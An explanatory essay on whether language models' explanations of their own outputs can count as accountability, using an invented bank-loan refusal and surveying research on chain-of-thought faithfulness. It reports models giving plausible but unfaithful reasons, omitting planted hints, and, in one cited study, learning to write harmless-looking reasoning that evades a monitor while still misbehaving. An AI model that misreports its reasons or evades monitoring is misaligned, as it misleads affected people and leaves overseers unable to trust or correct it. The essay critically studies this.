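# Can an AI system's explanation of itself count as giving account?

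## What does giving account require?

People and organizations that hold power over others often have to explain and justify what they did to someone who can question them, judge them and make sure that consequences follow. This arrangement is usually called accountability, and the explanation and justification they give is their account. A language model, a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to write text of its own, will now give reasons for almost any output when a user asks, and the reasons tend to read well. A self-explanation is any statement by an AI system about why it produced an output. People disagree about whether a self-explanation can ever serve as an account.

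Suppose a bank lets a language model decide on personal loans. A woman applies, giving her income, debts, address and work history. She has worked in the same trade for nine years, the last eight months with her present employer. The model turns her down and then writes the letter the bank sends her. According to the letter, the bank could not approve the loan because her employment history is too short.

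The letter looks ordinary. "Length of employment" is one of the standard reasons a lender can tick on the sample refusal form from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator. It is less usual for a language model to make the decision. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, a 2026 paper on credit risk, reports that a different technique, large sets of small decision trees, dominates the benchmarks for credit scoring. But researchers have tried language models at the task. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) tested four small, freely available models on predicting whether borrowers would repay. They scored between 0.59 and 0.67 on a measure where guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking of borrowers gets 1.

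### The parts of accountability

The word comes from bookkeeping. In 1085 William I required the property holders of England to render a count of what they possessed. Rulers long called their subjects to account, but now citizens call the authorities to account. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), a study of European government, recounts this history and gives a definition that later writers on AI have adopted. In its shortest form, accountability is "the obligation to explain and justify conduct". In full, it is a relationship between an actor and a forum in which the actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can put questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may have to bear consequences. In *Two Concepts of Accountability*, Bovens later distinguished this mechanism from accountability as a virtue, which people have in mind when they call an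 official accountable as praise for the official's behaviour. A bank could deserve that praise even if no one could hold it to account, and the mechanism is what matters for the refused loan.

For Bovens, the actor can be an individual or an organization. He describes a "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a decision that outsiders cannot tell who did what. Courts and regulators often get round this by turning to the organization itself. The loan refusal also involves several parties. *LAAF* (Chaturvedi, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026), a review of accountability for language models, distinguishes the providers who supply a model, the integrators who build a product around it, the deployers who use it and the overseers. The bank is the deployer here, and it may have bought both the model and the product from other companies.

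The forum could be the applicant, a regulator, an ombudsman or a court. The applicant is a rather weak forum by herself. Bovens doubts that clients and interest groups are always full accountability forums, because they often lack the means to judge and sanction. But he does not require the forum to impose the consequences itself. An ombudsman usually cannot do so, and relies on a parliament that can put pressure on a minister. The applicant can likewise take her complaint to a body with more power over the bank.

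The bank must also be under an obligation to give its account. The obligation may be informal, or even self-imposed, as with a voluntary audit, but the bank must not be free to offer whatever account it pleases. It has to address a particular forum, which is why Bovens refuses to equate transparency with accountability. A bank that published the workings of its loan model on its website would give forums information they could use, but no forum would have to look at it. Chaturvedi and colleagues make a similar point about explanations when they write that "explainability without accountability is description without judgement".

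A letter alone does not provide for questioning. Suppose the applicant replies that it is strange to hold eight months with one employer against someone with nine years in the trade. For the relationship to be one of accountability, someone has to respond to her point, and she has to be able to challenge both the information (is that really what decided it?) and the conduct (should it have?). The bank could let her put the question to the same language model, which would reply within seconds, but it is not obvious whether that would count as the bank answering her.

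After asking its questions, the forum passes judgement, and consequences may follow. Scholars disagree about whether accountability requires the possibility of consequences. Some hold that reporting, justifying and debating are enough. Bovens sides with those who require at least the possibility of a sanction, since that separates being held to account from volunteering information. He prefers the word "consequences" because a forum may also reward, and because bad publicity can hurt as much as a fine. Kun (2025), in *Can AI be Accountable?*, applies the definition to AI, with bank loans among the examples, and holds that there is no accountability without a sanction. Kun also records Lindberg's narrower view that the only sanction that belongs to accountability is one for failing to answer or answering inadequately. In the loan case, Lindberg would count a regulator's fine as part of accountability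 if the bank was fined because the letter misled the applicant, but not if it was fined for refusing a creditworthy customer.

### Explaining, justifying, apologizing

Bovens includes both "explain" and "justify", which are different tasks. Explaining the refusal means stating which facts in the application caused the model to refuse it. Justifying the refusal means showing that it was right by some standard the forum accepts, such as the bank's lending policy or the law. Olsen, quoted in *An Interactionist View of Accountability*, draws much the same distinction. He lists establishing facts and assigning causes as one task of accountability, and applying normative standards to the conduct and the reasons given as another. He also includes the capacity to sanction.

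The two can come apart in either direction. Imagine that the model refused the loan because of the applicant's postcode. "Your postcode" would then explain the refusal completely and justify nothing; it might well incriminate the bank. Or imagine that the bank has a written policy of lending only to people with a year or more in their present job. Eight months is then a perfectly good ground for refusal, and a letter that cites it offers a justification, even if the model gave those eight months no weight at all. (Whether a good reason that played no part in a decision can still justify the decision is a dispute of its own.)

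An apology neither justifies a decision nor explains what caused it. In CFPB's *Sample Form C-5* (2022), a model letter, the lender is "sorry to advise" the applicant of the refusal and gives no reason, but offers a statement of reasons if she asks within 60 days. The "sorry" is only polite. A real apology would admit that the refusal was wrong instead of justifying it, and she still wouldn't know what caused it. Language models apologize readily when users complain, but an applicant who received such an apology would know no more about her refusal than before.

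She also needs more than a general description of the system. CFPB's *Sample Form C-3* (2022) includes a paragraph explaining that a scoring system assigns numerical values to the items in an application, based on the repayment histories of many earlier customers. Every applicant could receive that paragraph, so this applicant cannot learn from it what counted against her.

### Kinds of machine explanation

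The bank's letter is a post-hoc rationale, which the system wrote after the decision because the bank wanted one. Nothing in the procedure ties the letter to whatever produced the decision. The model's input includes both the application and the word "refused", so it can compose a reason that fits them, as an outsider could.

Many current models also write a chain of thought, which is text in which they work through the problem before giving a final answer. For the loan, it might run to several paragraphs on income, debts and the change of employer, and end in a refusal. In the documentation page *Thinking*, Anthropic describes its Claude models as drawing on this text to produce the answer. The chain of thought therefore deserves more attention than the letter, because it can be part of what caused the refusal and a letter written afterwards cannot. It still may not report everything that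 mattered.

Users often cannot see a model's raw chain of thought. Anthropic never returns it to customers. They can get a summary written by a different model, but many of the company's models return no reasoning text by default. OpenAI, which makes the GPT models, also withholds the raw reasoning and provides a summary on request. A sample summary in its documentation, for a question about the capital of France, is in the first person ("I'm looking at a straightforward question") and reads as though it were the reasoning itself. Developers can see the raw text if they run OpenAI's open-weight models, which anyone can download, as the company explains in *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss*. In the loan example, a bank renting a model from either company has no setting that would give it the full chain of thought, so it could not show the full chain of thought to a court.

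Feature-importance scores are a different sort of thing, because a separate tool computes them and the model has no say in the matter. The most common tool in credit risk is SHAP. It splits a single prediction into a sum:

prediction = baseline + contribution of feature 1 + contribution of feature 2 + …

The baseline is the average prediction over some reference group of applicants. The contribution of a feature such as income is the change in the prediction when the tool reveals the applicant's actual income, averaged over every order in which it could reveal the features. *Making Sense of the Unsensible* (2025) works through an invented loan refusal of this kind. The applicant's credit score of 580 contributes −0.35, an annual income of $25,000 contributes −0.25 and a debt of $10,000 contributes −0.15, all lowering the chance of approval. Length of employment contributes +0.10, so the four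 together put the applicant 0.65 below the baseline. If a bank with those scores had sent the letter about a short employment history, it would have attributed the refusal to the only one of the four features that counted in the applicant's favour.

Few applicants could use a list of decimals, so some lenders' researchers give the scores to a language model to turn into prose. *Could Large Language Models work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools in Credit Risk* (2026) distinguishes a model that translates scores from one that has to identify the important features itself. Only the translating model has computed scores to follow, and even it can add things. In the invented refusal, the system tells the applicant that 580 is below the usual minimum for approved applications, but the scores contain no minimum.

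### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it correctly reports what produced the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces its reader. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued that researchers kept confusing these two properties and that this was dangerous.

The loan letter is plausible whatever happened inside the model, because lenders do worry about people who have just changed jobs, as the applicant had. The letter is also faithful if the eight months decided the outcome, but if the postcode did, it is false and just as convincing. A faithful explanation can also seem implausible. If the model had refused the applicant because she typed her address in capital letters, and the letter told her so, she would probably take it for a mistake.

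Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about the plausible but unfaithful explanation of these possibilities. Their example is a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and believes the explanation attached to it. In the loan case the harm would be slower. The applicant stays in a job she dislikes until she has been there two years, applies again, and is refused again because of her postcode. Meanwhile, a regulator who reads the letters finds an ordinary lending criterion and no reason to look further. *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* adds that a fluent but groundless rationale can persuade an applicant more than the correct one would. There is reason to expect such rationales from language models in particular, because developers train them on text that people wrote and reward them for answers that resemble a person's. According to *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*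 (2024), this makes their self-explanations plausible by default.

Reading the letter more carefully does not show whether it matches the model's workings. As Jacovi and Goldberg point out, people who could tell by inspection would already understand the model and would not need the explanation. A survey of whether applicants found their letters clear and sensible would measure plausibility. Even if people made better decisions after reading the explanations, that would not show that the explanations matched the model's workings. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users soon learn to trust the answers with nicer-looking highlights and do better at their task, though the highlights have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

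One has to test the system instead. In a counterfactual test, someone changes a feature of the input and sees whether the output changes as the explanation implies. Here the bank or a regulator would change eight months to eight years, leave the rest of the application alone and run it again. If the result is still a refusal, the original refusal did not depend on employment history alone. Employment history may still have been part of the reason, because if her debts were also enough for a refusal, changing her employment history would not change the result. A single test can therefore mislead, and SHAP scores depend on their own assumptions about how features combine. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes all such methods as proxies, since nobody can observe the decision process directly, and describes their validity as an open problem.

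For this reason among others, Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for its purpose, on a given kind of task or for a particular decision, rather than simply whether it is faithful. Any explanation short enough to read leaves something out. Results vary a good deal even within one study. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations helped predict what models would do, but a few were highly misleading.

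However, faithfulness covers only the explaining half of an account. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that expressly distinguishes faithfulness from giving good arguments for the right answer. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) holds that someone who receives an explanation from an AI system wants to understand the decision process, not to be persuaded that the decision was correct. A forum in Bovens's sense also wants to understand, but it demands a justification too, which it will then judge. The postcode letter would pass every test of faithfulness and still fail before such a forum.

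### Four roles for the letter

The letter about the short employment history might play any of four roles.

- It might be an account that the machine itself gives, with the model as the actor and the applicant as its forum. This requires that a model can be an actor at all, which Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues (2026), in *No One to Blame*, deny on the ground that AI systems lack capacities that accountability presupposes.
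- It might be the bank's account. The model would then have drafted the letter much as a clerk might, and the bank would have adopted it: taken the explanation as its own and accepted responsibility for it.
- It might be evidence. A regulator or court would receive it from no one in particular, as it would a log file, and would decide how much weight it can bear. *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) takes roughly this attitude when it treats models' self-explanations as claims to check against SHAP scores.
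- Or it might be none of these, just a second output of the system that refused the loan, in the form of a reason.

Some of these roles are compatible. The same letter could be the bank's account to the applicant and the regulator's evidence against the bank.

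## How often do AI systems misreport why they answered as they did?

Whichever role the letter plays, the applicant will want to know whether her employment history really decided the refusal. Nobody can look up the true reason, so researchers create situations in which they already know part of the truth. In a planted-hint test they add a cue that sways the answer, then check whether the explanation mentions it. In an intervention test they cut short or corrupt the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Almost all of this work studies chains of thought on exam questions, so it bears only indirectly on the bank's letter, which the model wrote after the refusal.

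### Planted hints

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an early version of this test, published by Turpin and colleagues in 2023. Turpin and colleagues rearranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one always had the same letter. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often picked that letter even when it was wrong, and supported it with detailed reasoning that never mentioned the order of the options. Accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a suite of tasks.

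In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested six kinds of hint on two models that write long chains of thought, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The chains of thought that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that included it, so a long, detailed explanation is not evidence that a model has reported what changed its answer.

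Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, repeated the test on 12 open-weight models. Each model first answered 498 questions without hints. Of these, 300 came from MMLU, which has exam questions in 57 subjects, and 198 from GPQA Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions. The model then answered each question again with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong option. One hint attributed that option to a Stanford professor, and another to the model itself in an earlier conversation. Three more presented it as the answer key in the question's metadata, as the answer the automatic grader expected, or as information obtained through unauthorized access to the answer database. The sixth only moved the option to position A. Young counted a hint as influential only if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times with the five worded hints. Another model, Claude Sonnet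 4, then judged whether the chain of thought openly depended on the hint.

The models disclosed the hint in 69.7% of those cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, with no clear relation to model size. Models disclosed the stolen answer key 79.4% of the time, the professor 53.9% and their own supposed earlier answer only 35.5%. Young suggests that training encourages models to flag ethical violations, which would explain why they disclosed the stolen key most often. None of the six hints closely resembles a postcode on a loan application, which is an ordinary line on a form with no wording to mark it as improper.

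These percentages depend heavily on the judging method. Young also ran a second procedure, which searched the chain of thought for telltale phrases, counted any match as disclosure, and passed the remaining cases to a panel of three other models. It gave a disclosure rate of 82.6% overall and 97.3% for the professor hint, where Sonnet 4 had given 53.9%. The procedures count different things, so a chain of thought that notes the professor's opinion and then argues for the answer on scientific grounds passes the phrase search but can fail with a judge that checks whether the reasoning depends on the professor. Young's figures rank Qwen3.5-27B seventh by one procedure and first by the other, although he maintains that the ranking of the models is stable across the two.

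This dispute matters to a forum. Suppose the bank's letter listed the applicant's postcode among the details considered, but gave her employment history as the reason for the decision. The letter would pass the phrase search, but she still wouldn't know that the postcode had determined the outcome.

Estimates of how often DeepSeek-R1 discloses hints vary widely. Chen and colleagues found that it did so 39% of the time, while Chua and Evans, cited by Barez and colleagues, found 59%. Young's two procedures gave 74.8% and 94.8%. He attributes his higher rates, compared with Chen's, to more explicit hints, possible updates to the model and a broader definition of disclosure. Cornish and Rogers, whom Young also cites, found that on 445 logic puzzles the model mentioned harmful hints 94.6% of the time and helpful ones less than 2%. I doubt that DeepSeek-R1 has a rate of misreporting that is independent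 of the type of hint and the judge.

Critics also object that the tests use artificial hints, such as notes from Stanford professors, that do not appear in real applications. Zaman and Srivastava argue that a chain of thought can be faithful without naming the hint, so counting mentions would overstate unfaithfulness. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this concern but reply that any notable degree of unfaithfulness is still dangerous. Their reply is a fair argument against trusting chains of thought in general, but it does not show how often they mislead outside the tests.

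Even a perfectly measured disclosure rate would not be enough for an applicant to work out how likely her own letter is to be false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the model refuses 1,000 people, 100 of them because of their postcode. If three in four of those 100 letters mention the postcode, 25 leave it out, and the other 900 letters correctly give some other reason. A letter that does not mention the postcode then has about a 3% chance of being false (25 in 925). If 500 of the refusals are because of the postcode, the chance rises to 20% (125 in 625) at the same disclosure rate. Hint tests estimate only the disclosure rate, and cannot be used to measure how often something improper decides a real case, because the researchers add the hints themselves.

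The design is more useful as a counterfactual test on the applicant's own file. If a regulator changes only her postcode and the refusal becomes an approval, her letter left out something that mattered. Passing the test would not show that the letter is complete, however, because Barez and colleagues point out that a model that mentions a planted hint may still have omitted other causes.

### Hidden reasoning and visible answers

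Sonnet 4 read the models' chains of thought, whereas an applicant will usually see only the text that follows. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, went back to the same 12 models and searched the two texts separately for words connected with the hint. In 10,506 cases where a model had followed a hint, the results were:

| Where hint-related words appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
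| Chain of thought only | 55.4% |
| Both texts | 32.4% |
| Neither text | 11.8% |
| Visible answer only | 0.5% |

In an extreme case, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, such words appeared in 93% of the chains of thought and in none of the 819 visible answers. For Qwen3.5-27B, they appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer in just 19.6% of cases.

A word search is a crude measure, as Young concedes. It misses paraphrases, and some search terms, such as "source" and "evaluation", are common enough to appear by chance in a long chain of thought. The models were also told to choose an answer, not to say what had influenced them, so leaving out the hint is less serious than leaving it out of a letter meant to give the reason.

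Still, the finding suggests a check. A bank that runs an open-weight model can keep the chain of thought for every refusal, and a regulator can compare it with the letter. If the postcode appears in the chain of thought but not in the letter, the bank needs to explain the omission. Where the provider withholds the chain of thought, neither the bank nor the regulator can make the comparison. A comparison would probably also have found nothing in the 11.8% of cases with no relevant words in either text.

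### Cutting and corrupting the chain of thought

Intervention tests change the chain of thought and check whether the answer changes. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) on eight multiple-choice tasks. They collected 100 chains of thought per question, cut each one off after every sentence in turn, and had the model answer from what remained. If the answer stays the same when reasoning is removed, the model did not need that reasoning to reach it.

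The results varied widely by task. The chain of thought changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, but less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and one set of elementary science facts.

In a second experiment, Lanham and colleagues inserted a mistake into the model's written reasoning and let the model continue from there. One question states that 30% of a fictional people own a television and that 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied these to get 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the middle of the reasoning, the model arrived at 6%, which was not among the options, and chose 4.67% instead of 7.2%. In that case the written steps plainly affected the answer. Across the eight tasks, inserted mistakes affected answers most on roughly the same tasks as cutting the reasoning short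 did.

Lanham and colleagues also found that larger models produced less faithful reasoning on most of the tasks. This may be because a more capable model can answer without the written steps and so relies on them less.

In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took questions that a model had answered correctly in three or more steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could ignore the corruption, correct it openly, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the percentage of continuations that ended in a wrong answer, which Jia and Mu treat as following the corrupted step.

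| Model | Grade-school arithmetic | MMLU exam questions | Hard reasoning problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 3.9 | 22.3 | 40.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 12.4 | 62.8 | 65.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-7B | 5.1 | 2.7 | 16.8 |

The written steps mattered more on harder tasks for Gemma and Llama. But Jia and Mu had mostly altered numbers in the arithmetic tasks and inserted false statements in the others, so the kind of corruption, rather than the difficulty, might have been responsible. When they tested the missing combinations on Gemma, false statements in easy arithmetic misled it only 6.5% of the time, while altered numbers in hard multi-step arithmetic misled it 64.5% of the time. Two human annotators then checked a random sample of the hard reasoning problems and found that Gemma had followed the error in 24% of cases, compared with 44% according to the automatic labels. This weakened the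 result but did not overturn it.

These findings support a common reply to the pessimists, that reasoning tends to be more faithful when the model needs it. But needing the text is not quite the same as reporting faithfully. Among the MMLU subjects, Gemma followed corrupted steps most often (53.7%) on "global facts", where there is little to reason through. Some of the corruptions are only confident statements of a wrong option, which a model unsure of the fact may have accepted. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had special training in reasoning, resisted corruption on all three sets, and its results did not rise steadily with difficulty. All three models are small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

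A chain of thought might be accurate even if it doesn't affect the model's answer. Jia and Mu say that they measured whether the text constrains the answer, not whether it reflects the computation inside the model. An intervention test can show that the written reasoning affected the answer, but it can't rule out other influences that the model left out.

Lending may count as a hard task in this sense, because the small language models in the earlier credit study predicted repayment poorly. That would be some reason to take the loan model's chain of thought seriously, though neither intervention study tested lending. But a forum could not assume from an average result that any given sentence about the applicant's employment had made a difference, because corrupting a step usually left the answer right on Gemma's hardest set.

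### Reasoning after the answer is settled

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, looked for the point at which a model settles on its answer. They studied two much larger models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer partway through a chain of thought:

- A probe, which is a small program trained to read the answer off the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally as it processes text.
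- Forced answering, in which the researchers interrupt the model and make it choose.
- A monitor, here Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash, which reads the text so far and names the answer the text has settled on, if any.

On MMLU questions, the probe and forced answering predicted the final answer well from the beginning, long before the monitor could find it in the text. The models kept writing as if they had not yet settled on an answer. On the harder GPQA Diamond questions, the predictions started out poor and improved together. Boppana and colleagues measured the mismatch by the difference in how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy rose over the course of the text. For DeepSeek-R1, it was 0.417 on MMLU and only 0.012 on GPQA Diamond. For GPT-OSS-120B, the two values were closer, at 0.435 and 0.227, so even on hard questions the text can reveal the answer later than the probe can predict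 it.

A model can settle on an answer early and still state its reason correctly. The loan model might settle on a refusal as soon as it processes the eight months, then write several paragraphs that end by correctly giving the eight months as the reason. But those paragraphs would misreport the deliberation. If they describe weighing her nine years in the trade against her recent change of employer, a court might conclude that someone or something had considered the nine years, when they could not have changed the result.

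Signs of hesitation are more informative, up to a point. Boppana and colleagues found that backtracking and sudden realizations occurred almost exclusively in responses where the probe also showed large shifts. They got inconsistent results on whether the two happened at the same moment. A "wait" in the loan model's chain of thought would be some evidence that the case was close, but it would not reliably show which consideration decided it.

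### Which steps mattered

A forum with the full chain of thought in front of it would still have to work out which sentences counted. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, tested whether a reader can do this from the text. They defined the importance of a step as the difference it makes to the probability of the final answer:

importance of a step = P(same final answer, continuing from after the step) − P(same final answer, continuing from before it)

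To estimate these probabilities, they had the model continue 50 times from each point in its reasoning on mathematics problems. In one geometry problem, the model twice wrote that it might have made a mistake and should check. The first check changed nothing, but the second, worded almost identically, uncovered a sign error and raised the probability of the final answer from about 52% to about 94%.

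Only around 2% of the main model's steps had a clear effect. The readers were other language models, and the best one without special training scored about one-ninth of the highest score that noise in the data allowed. Readers trained for the task did reasonably well when the final answer was wrong. But in a test on familiar kinds of problem, only 8% to 16% of the steps they ranked as most important had a clear effect when the answer was right.

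No people took part, and the main model was tiny by current standards, so we can't safely conclude that a judge or a loan officer must do as badly. Importance in this sense also differs from logical necessity. A step can be indispensable to an argument and still score zero, because the model would have produced something equivalent anyway. The geometry example is still discouraging for the applicant. If the chain of thought in her case mentions both her debts and her employment history, a forum can only guess which sentence mattered more unless somebody reruns the model.

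Du and colleagues also applied their method to the planted-hint test. They gave a small model 100 anecdotes and asked who was in the wrong. At least one reasoning step had a clear effect in 58% of its responses without a hint, but in only 15% with one. A strong hint may therefore itself cause the reasoning to have little effect on the answer, which strengthens the complaint about artificial hints.

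### The case against relying on chain of thought

Barez and colleagues draw on much of this evidence to argue that a chain of thought is not, by itself, an explanation. They set four conditions for a faithful explanation. Its steps must be causally relevant, so that replacing a step with its opposite would affect the answer. The conclusion must depend on the stated reasoning and not on an unstated factor. The reasoning must be complete, disclosing every critical cause but not necessarily every internal computation. It must also be sound by the standards of the field, such as logic or law.

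The last requirement, soundness, fits poorly with the others. Barez and colleagues say that it is not strict, because a model can reason badly, but then list it among criteria they consider jointly necessary. A chain of thought containing "refused because of the postcode" would be faithful if that were the real reason, but it would still be unsound, so soundness seems to belong with justification.

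They distinguish three ways in which chains of thought go wrong, and these are not equally bad for a forum. When a model follows a hint and makes up other reasons, the text is actively misleading. When it makes an error and silently corrects it, the text is partly useful. It might give the long side of a triangle as 16 and later add up the sides using the correct 13, and anyone can spot that inconsistency without access to the model. When it uses a shortcut without mentioning it, the text is incomplete, and only examining the model's internals will reveal this. For example, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a sort of lookup table for approximate sums with more exact calculation. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits, as children learn to do at school. This example is the closest to the bank's letter, since the model gave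 its explanation on request, after the fact.

Barez and colleagues think the architecture of language models is part of the reason their explanations can be wrong. A model carries out many computations in parallel and often has several ways of reaching the same answer, while a chain of thought presents a single sequence of steps. They acknowledge that much of the evidence for this comes from smaller models.

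They also worry that other researchers take chains of thought at face value. They had GPT-4o classify excerpts from 1,000 recent papers on the technique, and 21.7% relied on the chain of thought as a true account of how the model works. In medicine, 14 of 35 papers did so, as did 3 of 13 in law and finance, though 13 papers are too few for that figure to mean much.

The evidence is mixed on whether better models misreport their reasons less often. Lanham and colleagues found that larger models did worse, but Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints far more often than DeepSeek-V3, which lacks R1's training in reasoning (59% against 7%). In Young's first study, the newer of two DeepSeek models and the newer of two Qwen models also disclosed more. Training can also make chains of thought less reliable. Baker and colleagues, cited by Barez and colleagues, rewarded models for chains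 of thought that looked harmless to a monitor, and the models learned to write harmless-looking text while still misbehaving.

Others argue that the chain of thought is part of the computation on hard tasks, or that it is a useful warning signal even when incomplete. Barez and colleagues largely accept both points and do not want anyone to stop using it. They want claims about what it explains to come with tests, and its faithfulness to be checked task by task.

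A last objection is that people misreport their reasons too, so the standard is unfairly high. Barez and colleagues reply, in part, that in critical matters we can check what people say against documents and other direct evidence, whereas users often accept a chain of thought without checking it. A regulator who doubts a loan officer's stated reason can compare it with the file, the lending policy and the officer's other decisions. The regulator could check the model's letter in the same way, and could also rerun the application with a different postcode, which is not possible with a loan officer who remembers the case.

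## What can be learned from an AI system's explanation even so?

A reader can still learn from an incomplete explanation. The refused applicant wants to know what will happen if she applies again. If the letter is right about her employment history, she should expect a better result after a few more years in the job, and no change if she only moves to another part of town. Anyone who can run the model can check both predictions.

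### Predicting the next decision

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* turns this idea into a measure. Its premise is that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. In each trial, a second model, the predictor, receives a question and the first model's answer, and has to predict how the first model will answer a slightly different question. It predicts once without the first model's explanation and once with it. The researchers then calculate the normalized simulatability gain:

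normalized gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

Suppose the predictors are right 70% of the time without explanations and 80% of the time with them. The gain is 0.10 divided by 0.30, or one third, which is the share of errors the explanations removed. A rise from 94% to 96% would also give a gain of one third. Dividing by the original error rate adjusts for how little room already accurate predictors have to improve. A negative gain would mean that the explanations made the predictions worse.

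The researchers applied this to 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets on subjects such as heart disease, diabetes, income and employee resignations. In most pairs, the second question described another case from the same dataset that differed in at most two features. Every model's explanations helped, with gains of 11.0% to 36.5%, or 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points of accuracy.

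Models do not always answer the same question in the same way, which accounts for part of the shortfall from 100%. For Qwen3-32B, even a predictor that knew the model's most likely answer to every question would have scored a gain of only 77.8%. The model's explanations achieved 35.6%, so they still left out much that was predictable.

Planted-hint tests detect when a model leaves out something specific, while this measure scores an explanation on whatever it gets right, so a model can do badly on one and well on the other without either result being wrong. The measure is also an average, so a model can score well and still give some very bad explanations. The researchers called an explanation highly misleading if all five of their predictors made the wrong prediction after reading it. This happened in 15.1% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, around 7% for most of the larger models, and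 5.8% for Gemini 3 Flash.

One of these cases is a variant of the trolley problem. If GPT-5.2 did nothing, four men would die, and if it swerved, four women would die. It chose to do nothing, and explained that with equal numbers on each side it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. The researchers then swapped the genders, so that doing nothing would kill the four women. By its stated principle, the model should have done nothing again, but it chose to swerve into the men.

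Someone who read only the first explanation would have found a respectable moral principle applied to a case it fits. Only the second case shows that the principle did not determine the answer, since the men die both times. Each model answered each question once, so a single reversal could be chance, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question, which makes chance less likely.

Moral dilemmas also produced the lowest average gain of the seven datasets, at 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for diabetes, yet a forum is likely to want explanations most where the decision is morally contested. The results for the income data, which is closer to lending, are more encouraging. Changing a person's race, sex or age did not make a misleading explanation more likely, whereas changing education or occupation did. The researchers conclude that the main problem is models struggling to put the relevant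 considerations into words, rather than hiding social bias. However, postcode was not among the features, and nobody had given these models a reason to conceal anything.

### What human readers gain

The predictors in that study were language models, which may make better use of an explanation than people do. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, ran a similar test with both language models and people. They showed 28 volunteers a yes/no question and GPT-4's answer, and asked them to predict GPT-4's answer to a follow-up question, first without its explanation and then with it. With the explanation, the volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, while their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, or about 14 more correct predictions out of 700.

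Some of the extra confidence may have come from looking at the question a second time. Even so, the volunteers felt they had learned much more than they had. Language models improved far more in the same role. Post-hoc rationales raised a weaker judge model's accuracy by about 32 percentage points on average and a stronger one's by about 16. These figures are not strictly comparable with the volunteers', because the judge models could answer that the information was insufficient, while the volunteers had to guess. But they suggest that gains measured with language models overstate how much an applicant would learn from her letter.

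Hong and Roth also asked the volunteers to write down how they made each prediction. Explanations helped when they stated a criterion that also applied to the follow-up question, but made predictions worse when they contained a persuasive detail irrelevant to it. One volunteer noticed that GPT-4 had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, and concluded that it would call police work dangerous. In such cases, people sometimes abandoned a correct prediction.

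By this standard the bank's letter is poor even if it is true. The applicant cannot tell from "too short" whether four more months would be enough or four more years. A letter stating that the model required at least twelve months in the present job would help her predict later decisions, and a regulator could test the claim.

People can use an explanation to predict the model, but also to judge whether it got a case right, which the applicant may be unable to check herself. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) set up a situation of this kind in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. They gave high-school graduates problems from a very hard engineering entrance exam, along with answers from DeepSeek-R1, half of which were wrong. Participants judged whether each answer was correct and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment. They were split into five groups of 25,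 and each group saw something different alongside the answer.

| What readers saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 60.9% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Summary of the chain of thought | 64.6% | 52% | 56.2% |
| Post-hoc argument for the answer | 75.0% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Full chain of thought | 76.0% | 55% | 60.4% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 47% | 60.4% |

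(The column on wrong answers follows arithmetically from the two beside it.)

Palod and colleagues conclude that chains of thought and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments for and against make readers better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their figures only partly support this. The one-sided argument did make people accept more wrong answers. But the full chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by 15 points and of wrong answers by only about 2, and its readers judged as accurately as those who saw both sides. Of the answers accepted by the group given no explanation, 47.3% were wrong, the highest proportion of any group. The researchers attribute this to the participants' limited knowledge. With only about 100 wrong answers per group, several of these differences could be due to chance.

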